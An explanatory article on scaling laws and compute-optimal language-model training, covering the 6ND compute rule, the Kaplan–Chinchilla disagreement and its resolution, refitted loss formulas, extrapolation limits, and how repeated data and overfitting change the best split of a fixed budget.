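# Compute-Optimal Training, Scaling Laws and How Fast AI Can Improve on a Fixed Compute Budget

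## Compute budgets and scaling laws in outline

Scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers fit the formulas to many small training runs and use them to predict what a larger run would achieve. Since a laboratory can usually do its largest run only once, it relies on these predictions to decide beforehand how to spend its budget. The formulas are also relevant to how far AI could keep improving if the supply of computing hardware stopped growing.

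### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, each about a word or less, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers then adapt the pretrained model with smaller, curated data sets and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, as Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*.

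The loss is the average error of those predictions. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of about 3.0. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero on ordinary text because nobody could predict every next word with certainty.

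Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) give the basic rule in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. Each step uses a small batch of data to calculate the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and then shifts all the parameters a little the opposite way. This changes θ to θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, ∇L is the gradient and η is the step size.

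### Counting the cost of a training run

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP in a run, and a simple rule gives it to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six comes from a forward pass and a backward pass through the network. In the forward pass, the computer makes a prediction, using almost every parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. This gives 2N operations per token, the figure used by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters, which takes twice as many operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the doubling. At each layer, the backward pass needs two calculations,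 each requiring as many operations as the forward pass. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, which gives the update. The other finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own update. The total is therefore six operations per parameter per token, two forward and four backward.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Six times 70 billion times 1.4 trillion is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The older model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper reports 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, which makes the rule's estimate about an eighth too low, close enough for most purposes. The two models show that nearly the same budget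 can produce very different models, and how best to divide it between parameters and tokens is a separate question.

The rule needs some care with newer designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so N has to mean the active parameters, as it does in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026), which also counts a token again each time the model processes it. The rule also leaves out the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. This compute grows with the length of the text, and *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that it exceeds the rest at around 64,000 tokens in a large model.

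### Power laws and shrinking gains

Two quantities follow a power law when multiplying one of them by some factor always multiplies the other by a matching factor, wherever one starts. For loss and training compute the law takes this form:

L = E + k / C^α

Here E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The second term is the reducible loss, where k is a constant and the exponent α determines how quickly this loss falls as compute grows. It follows, as Zhao and Ren point out, that ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α), and that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute.

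On ordinary axes such a curve drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, the reducible loss becomes a straight line with slope −α. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage. Progress still slows along the straight line, because each tenfold increase requires far more additional compute than the last and lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount.

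Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent by training Transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The network's proportions hardly mattered (varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect), but size, data and compute mattered a great deal. They found an exponent of about 0.05 when compute is spent in the best way, using a formula without a floor. The table applies that exponent to an imaginary run with a loss of 3.0.

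| Compute, relative to the first run | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | – |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 0.23 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 11%, so halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Loss does not measure usefulness, so a fall of a few tenths does not by itself show how the tasks a model can do will change.

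The exponent depends on how researchers fit the curve, especially on how they treat the floor. Only the reducible loss makes a straight line on a log-log plot, since the total loss should bend as it nears the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) re-examines six models from the public Pythia family and finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same training runs both ways and reports a compute exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with a floor of about 0.99. The choice matters little near the data, where both fits predict that a tenfold increase in compute will lower a loss of 3.0 by a little under 0.3, but the predictions diverge over many further tenfold increases. A bent line also fits these runs, with an exponent of 0.115 at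 small scales and only 0.032 at large ones, so a forecast from the small runs alone would have predicted too much improvement.

Scaling laws are less fixed than the word "law" suggests. Lavie and colleagues point out that the exponents can change with how the data is prepared, and that even the shape of the formula may be an artefact of how researchers fit it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model. A fitted curve describes one family of models, trained with one set of methods, over the range tested, and better methods shift the curve.

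### What a fixed budget can mean

"A fixed compute budget" has at least three meanings, and an argument that holds for one of them can fail for another.

A compute budget may mean a cap on the total FLOP used in one training run. Hoffmann and colleagues have this meaning in mind when they note that a developer often knows in advance how many chips are available and for how long. EleutherAI writes the calculation as C ≈ τT, where C is the total FLOP, τ is the number of operations the chips actually carry out per second, and T is the training time in seconds. In practice, chips run well below their peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% of the peak for pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip. At 25%, a thousand of these chips would need about four weeks for Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

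A laboratory's stock of chips is a different kind of limit, because chips keep supplying compute for as long as they run. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip with the same peak speed as the H800. If all of them ran at a quarter of their peak speed, they would perform roughly 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP per day. Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about two weeks of compute at that rate. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could therefore still train a model on ten times the compute of its last one, if it ran the training for ten times as long or used ten times as many of its chips.

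The third meaning of "compute budget" is a sum of money. To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu divide the total by the chips' actual speed to get chip-hours, then multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, Chinchilla's training run would cost between $1 million and $2 million. The same sum buys more FLOP when chips become faster or cheaper, so a fixed dollar budget does not always buy the same amount of compute. Laboratories' budgets have also been far from constant. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute spending at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is growing about fourfold a year. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's share prospectus put its compute costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

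### Training, experiments and inference

Only part of a laboratory's compute goes into training the models it releases. Training compute, in the narrow sense, is what the final training run of a released model uses. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, including by training trial models that the laboratory never releases. Inference compute is used to run finished models, for customers or, increasingly, as automated researchers inside the laboratory.

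Final training runs take a surprisingly small share of spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the total. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

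Inference takes less compute per token than training because it needs only the forward pass, about 2N operations instead of 6N. A model's total inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, which for Chinchilla is 4.2 trillion. Models in popular products reach that point. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and development and inference, while Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

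How compute is divided matters when the stock of chips is fixed, because compute used for one purpose is unavailable for others. If OpenAI had put its whole 2024 research compute budget into final training runs, it could have made them about ten times larger. With Kaplan's exponent, that would have given a one-time reduction in loss of about 11% and left no compute for finding out which methods to use next.

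### If the hardware stopped growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This pace may not last. Epoch AI notes that it requires exponentially growing amounts of capital, and that the largest laboratories now plan projects well beyond their current profits. Their compute has also been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that supply at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Taking over the rest would at least double their compute, but they could do it only once. Governments might also restrict compute.

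If the stock of chips and training methods both stayed fixed, a laboratory whose largest run took three months could use ten times the compute by training for two and a half years, and a hundred times by training for 25 years, with the shrinking gains shown in the table above. Progress through scale would continue, but very slowly.

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute. This raises algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed halves. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory that doubles its efficiency can train as if it had twice as many chips.

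This leaves open what would happen if hardware were frozen. Progress might stop because there were no software improvements left to find, or slow because they became ever harder to find. Or AI systems might take over so much of the research that each software improvement sped up the search for the next one, and progress kept accelerating with no new chips or additional people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this last case self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough for it, but was getting stronger.

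## How to split a training budget between model size and data

After a laboratory decides how much compute to use for a training run, it still has to choose the model's size. Since C ≈ 6ND, the same budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. The compute-optimal split between model size and data is the one that gives the lowest loss. Finding it is the most basic way to get more out of a fixed budget, because it requires no new chips or training method. The first widely used estimate of this split was badly wrong, and developers of the largest models followed it for about two years.

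### The case for bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any additional compute should go to a larger model. In their fits, the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 5.4 times as large and trained on about 1.9 times as many tokens. Larger models learned more from each token in their experiments, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop early, at a loss about 10% above the one it would eventually reach. By their calculation, this took 65% less compute than reaching the same loss with a smaller model trained to within 2% of its limit.

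Developers built models in line with Kaplan's law. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher had 1.1 tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had 0.5. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says the law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

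Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their rule increases data so slowly that, beyond some budget, the loss predicted from compute falls below the minimum possible with that much data. They estimated that this happens at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to break down at or before that point. Gopher's training budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP was within that range.

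### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split from these runs.

In the training-curve method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of fixed sizes, each size for four different lengths of time spanning a factor of 16, and then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the equal-compute method, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. For a given budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because a model that is too small cannot make use of all its data and one that is too large is trained on too little. The best size is the one with the lowest loss. In the formula method, they fitted an equation for the loss in terms of N and D to all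 the final losses and calculated the optimum from it.

The three methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, far below Kaplan's 0.73. An exponent near 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays roughly constant. For Gopher's budget, the training curves gave an optimum of 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, or 22 tokens per parameter. Developers came to use 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb.

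Chinchilla was trained with nearly the same compute as Gopher to test this prediction. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broader collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also takes much less compute to run because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

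The comparison was imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates), the way of splitting text into tokens and the mix of training data. Chinchilla's larger data set may also have contained more of the test material, so they gave less weight to the language-modelling benchmarks than to MMLU and BIG-bench. They had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, such a wide and consistent gap across tasks was hard to explain if the larger model had been the right choice.

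### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, the step size η in the basic training rule, had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually raise the learning rate from near zero during a short warm-up, then let it decay over the rest of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had set the decay to last about 130 billion tokens in every run, so their shorter runs stopped while the rate was still high and ended with a worse loss than they could have reached.

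The suspicion was mostly wrong. Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the suspected faults one after another, in more than 900 training runs. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent of N | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
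| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also decaying the learning rate fully in each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the network's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for every possible token, out of their compute count. That layer used about 10% of the compute in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest, so the smallest models seemed to need far less compute than they did. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For a small model, this could be longer than the ideal training run, so small models needed extra data to get past it. The batches, of about half a million tokens each, were also too large for small models, which would have trained for only a few hundred steps at the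 best split. Learning-rate decay, the first proposed explanation, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the runs that fully matched Hoffmann's result used no decay.

All these faults were worst in the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the fitted line. If they had affected every run equally, they would only have shifted the line up or down. An error in slope makes predictions worse the further the line is extended.

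Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion largely by algebra. Kaplan's parameter count leaves out the embedding, the table that converts each token into numbers the network can process. The embedding is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of Kaplan's count and applied it to the range of sizes Kaplan had studied, which gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left the embedding out.

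Differences in counting explain most of the gap in Pearce and Song's analysis but little more than a third in Porian's. This is partly because the two studies start from different figures. Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.88, and the published 0.73 already included an adjustment for batch size. Both studies still support an exponent near 0.5.

### What the refit corrected

Hoffmann's formula method also had a fault. At Chinchilla's scale it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, which is also roughly what Chinchilla was trained on. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula.

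Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one published exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the part of the loss due to limited data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They had also averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also made the results look far too certain. The published range for the exponent of N was 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

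The refit puts the exponent at 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Some of the constants remain uncertain. The estimate of 2085, for example, has a standard error of 1,293. However, errors in one constant can partly offset errors in another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its guidance held.

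### Deriving the best split

The best split follows from the general form of this formula by a short calculation:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the floor. The term A/N^α is the loss caused by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss caused by the limited amount of training. With a fixed budget, D is no longer free, because C = 6ND means that D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves N as the only unknown:

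L = E + A N^(−α) + B (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the size term and raises the data term. At the lowest loss the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA N^(−α−1) + βB (6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back gives a simple condition:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

At the best split, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as one per cent more tokens. If parameters would help more, the model is too small for its budget, and if tokens would help more, it is too large. Solving the condition for N, and then for D, gives:

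N* = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The asterisks mark the best values. When α and β are equal, both N* and D* grow as the square root of compute.

Putting N* and D* back into the formula shows how the loss falls when every budget is well split. Both remaining terms shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−κ), with

κ = αβ / (α+β)

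This is the power law for loss and compute, and its exponent now follows from the exponents for size and data. When α and β are about equal, κ is about half of either, because each increase in compute is split between a larger model and more tokens. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, points out that κ describes only how the loss responds to parameters and data. Faster chips or better software for running them make a given amount of compute easier to supply but don't change κ.

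### A worked example at Chinchilla's budget

With the refitted constants, the optimal split of a 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP budget is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was very close to this, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. At the optimum, the size term is 0.080 and the data term is 0.076. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 1.974.

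Since κ is 0.178, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, which lowers it from 0.157 to 0.104. The best model at that budget would have about 240 billion parameters and be trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens. The total loss would only fall from 1.974 to 1.921, because most of it is irreducible. Halving the reducible loss would take about 49 times the compute.

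Kaplan's formula, which has no floor, would instead take the loss from 1.97 to 1.76, below the floor in the refitted formula.

In the next table, the budget is fixed and the model's size varies. The last column compares the compute spent with the compute a run with a well-split budget would need to reach the same loss.

| Model size, relative to the best | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Compute spent, relative to a well-split run with the same loss |
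|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 18 billion | 5.4 trillion | 1.993 | 1.9 |
| Half | 37 billion | 2.7 trillion | 1.979 | 1.2 |
| Best size | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.974 | 1.0 |
| Double | 146 billion | 670 billion | 1.979 | 1.2 |
| Four times | 292 billion | 340 billion | 1.994 | 1.9 |
| Ten times | 730 billion | 130 billion | 2.031 | 5.6 |

A model twice or half the best size wastes less than a fifth of the compute, and Kaplan and colleagues also found in their own data that moderate departures from the best size waste little. Developers can therefore adjust model size for other reasons, such as scarce data or heavy later use. But a model four times too large uses nearly twice the compute needed to reach its loss, and one ten times too large uses more than five times the compute needed.

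Gopher was close to the fourfold case. With its 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.000. A run that split its compute well could have reached the same loss with half as much compute. Making the model even larger would have been a poor remedy, because matching Chinchilla's loss with only 300 billion tokens would take about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

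### A gain that comes only once

By this calculation, correcting the split helped a laboratory training models like Gopher about as much as doubling its compute would have. This gain in algorithmic efficiency required little beyond the experiments that revealed it. But a laboratory can make the gain only one time, because once the split is optimal, no further adjustment of model size against data lowers the loss. Any later improvement has to come from more compute or a better method.

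The size of the gain depended on when developers switched from Kaplan's rule to the refitted one. If the two rules agreed at some budget, Kaplan's would make the model 2.7 times too large at 100 times that budget and 7.4 times too large at 10,000 times. Between those two larger budgets, the waste would grow from a factor of 1.4 to almost 4. A later switch would therefore have saved more, but only because the laboratory had been wasting more compute before it.

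New training methods can change the scaling law's constants and so move the best split between parameters and tokens. Finding the new split lets a laboratory get the method's full benefit, but adjusting the split further gains nothing. Progress that kept accelerating on fixed hardware would need a long series of improvements, each multiplying the effect of the earlier ones. Adjusting the split can't provide that series because the most it can add is the improvement from the current split to the best one.

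### Whether the best ratio drifts with scale

The derivation does not show whether 20 tokens per parameter is right at every scale. The optimal ratio, D*/N*, is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With the refitted constants this exponent is −0.025, so a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the ratio by only about 16%. A slightly larger difference between α and β would make the ratio change noticeably with compute, and a different formula might too.

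In the additive formula, more data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling*, using 404 training runs from a published collection called Farseer and 134 of their own. They found that increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The additive formula predicted the loss well in the middle of the range but poorly at the edges, for large models with little data and small models with a lot of data.

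Their remedy is to raise the sum of the two terms to a power, k:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. On the two main sets of runs, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On three held-out runs of about 10²² FLOP, ten times the largest budget in their own grid, fitting k instead of fixing it at 1 cut the average error in the predicted loss from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the largest Farseer runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On Hoffmann's original measurements, the fitted k was 0.77, and neither formula was clearly better. The additive formula thus seems to describe some collections of runs fairly well and others poorly.

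The new exponent does not change the equation for the best split, because raising the sum to a power leaves its minimum in the same place. But fitting the new formula gives different values of A, B, α and β, and therefore a different recommended ratio. On the Farseer runs, the new formula's best number of tokens per parameter falls with compute as C^(−0.11). Two estimates that Videau and colleagues made from the measured losses, without assuming a formula, gave exponents of −0.14 and −0.15. Under the additive formula, the ratio rises slightly with compute. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that formula would recommend about 380 tokens per parameter, while the other estimates are between 20 and 40.

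That comparison is a large extrapolation, because its budget is nearly 5,000 times the largest in the Farseer grid. The direction of the drift also varies between studies. In Videau and colleagues' own runs, the fitted exponents imply a ratio that rises with compute. They attribute the difference to data and architecture, and add that poor tuning could also shift the apparent optimum. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at their highest budgets, which would favour more tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in which higher-quality data favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

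A developer therefore has good reason to measure the ratio of tokens to parameters for its own data and methods, though ignoring a modest drift wastes little compute. At a fixed budget, model size varies inversely with only the square root of the ratio. If the true ratio fell as C^(−0.14) and a laboratory held it constant while compute grew a thousandfold, its model would end up about 1.6 times too small. According to the refitted formula, the laboratory would then need about 9% more compute to reach the same loss. Even a tenfold error in the ratio would raise the compute needed by only about 60%.

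### How far the fits can be extrapolated

Chinchilla is a successful extrapolation. It was trained with the same budget as Gopher, about 190 times the largest budget in the equal-compute experiments (3 × 10²¹ FLOP). It confirmed that a much smaller model than Gopher would be better at that budget, but finding the exact optimum would have required several more runs of the same size. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, also cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabolas used to estimate the best model size for each budget.

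The uncertainty grows as the fit is extrapolated to larger compute budgets. At 10²⁶ FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit. A laboratory that chose about 13, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, would train a model at most 1.8 times too large or too small, and would probably waste at most about an eighth of its compute. That is a lot of money on a run of this size, but not enough to determine whether the model is worth training.

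Predictions of the loss itself are less reliable. In the worked example, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by 2.7%. The additive formula's predictions for the largest Farseer runs were off by 2.5% on average, an error nearly as large as that whole gain. The formula had explained more than 99% of the variation among runs inside the grid, so a close fit to existing runs gives little assurance that a forecast will be accurate. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys over 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that the choices researchers make in fitting can also change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check them.

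Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million, about eight times the largest in the fit. The prediction was accurate, but only after extensive tuning. When they tried four combinations of settings, such as learning rate, at each scale, they could see no law, and they needed 256 combinations for a good one. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

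Good tuning was not enough to make predictions reliable far beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs each. The resulting curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out because each had a different floor, and none of the small models came close enough to the floor to show where it was. This uncertainty can change which model design appears better at large scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two Transformer designs that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal numbers in a stable range. One design performed better at every scale they compared. It also stayed ahead in the extrapolation if both designs had the same floor, but the other eventually overtook it if each had its own fitted floor.

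## How scarce data, later use and reinforcement learning change the best split

The Chinchilla split is best only if the developer has unlimited fresh text, pays nothing to run the finished model and trains it only to predict the next token. Large developers rarely meet all three conditions. The best split of the same budget changes if text runs short, if millions of people will use the model, or if much of the compute goes to reinforcement learning.

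### What repeated text is worth

The refitted Chinchilla formula gives an optimum of about 36 trillion tokens of text for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute of the largest known training run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, far more slowly than training compute. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget for each run would not need more text every year, but one that used a fixed stock of chips for longer and longer runs would eventually run out of text.

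The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. One full pass through the text is an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and found that up to four epochs did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion tokens once. They described the declining value of repetition with a formula for effective data:

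D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R* is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and further repetition can never raise the total above 16. They concluded that additional compute should go to both parameters and epochs, and that epochs should grow slightly faster.

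In this formula, further epochs can become useless but never harmful. In practice they can do harm, because a model that is too large for its text, or goes through it too often, overfits: it memorises the training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this by comparing each run on repeated text with a run on fresh text that had the same model size and compute. For models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, the additional loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

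ΔL = 0.0203 z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) N / U

and R is the number of epochs. In words, z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Repetition therefore costs a large model more than a small one if both have the same text. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to fewer than four for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionately more web text, the best number stayed near four.

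With U fixed, compute is 6NRU, so a developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train for more epochs. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the best split raises both, each roughly as the square root of compute, and keeps 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. This lowers the loss only up to a point. With half a billion unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and with a billion, at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Within the range they studied, using more compute than this raises the loss.

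At that point, a run uses about 40 times the compute of a single well-split pass through the same text. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a developer with no new text would go through that 40-fold increase in a little over two years. However, the estimate comes from small models trained without weight decay, a standard protection against overfitting.

### Spending compute in place of data

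Kim and colleagues estimated how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. With the standard method, adding parameters or epochs eventually raised the loss, and the best result was 3.75. They then increased the weight decay, which limits memorisation by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Their largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. The loss then kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

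They did better still with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained independently on the same text. They estimated that with unlimited members of unlimited size, the loss would fall to 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The 5.17 figure rests on several layers of extrapolation, but the best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard method with 3.75 times as much text.

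Replacing data in this way takes much more compute. If each member made 16 passes through the text, as Kim and colleagues' rule for ensembles implies, the five models took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass through 200 million tokens. The finished model can be smaller than the ensemble, however. When an ensemble of eight models generated additional training text for a single 300-million-parameter model, that model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

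Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, include overfitting in the scaling law itself:

L = E + (L₀ − E) h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and T is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. The terms of h represent a model that is too small, too little training, and overfitting. Unlimited compute removes the training term. A larger N then shrinks the size term but raises the overfitting term, and h is lowest at

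N* = (αa U^δ / γc)^(1/(α+γ))

Above this size, the lowest achievable loss rises however long training lasts. Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine collections of training runs, five of them from earlier studies of language models. It predicted held-out runs better than the rival formulas in 16 of 18 tests. But its constants describe one training method at a time, and Kim and colleagues eliminated the rise in loss over the range they tested by using stronger weight decay. The largest useful model therefore depends on the training method as well as the amount of text.

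In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) describe when more compute barely lowers the loss. They call a run compute-bound if more passes through the text would still lower the loss, data-bound if only new text would, and model-bound if only a larger model would. To find where repetition stops helping, they let Muennighoff's constant R* vary with model size and with unique tokens per parameter, and fitted it to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters.

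At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fit gives an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. Extending the fit to 70 billion parameters, over 100 times the largest model they trained, gives about 0.6. Unlimited repetition would then help only as much as adding 60% more unique text, and would cut the part of the loss due to limited data by less than a fifth.

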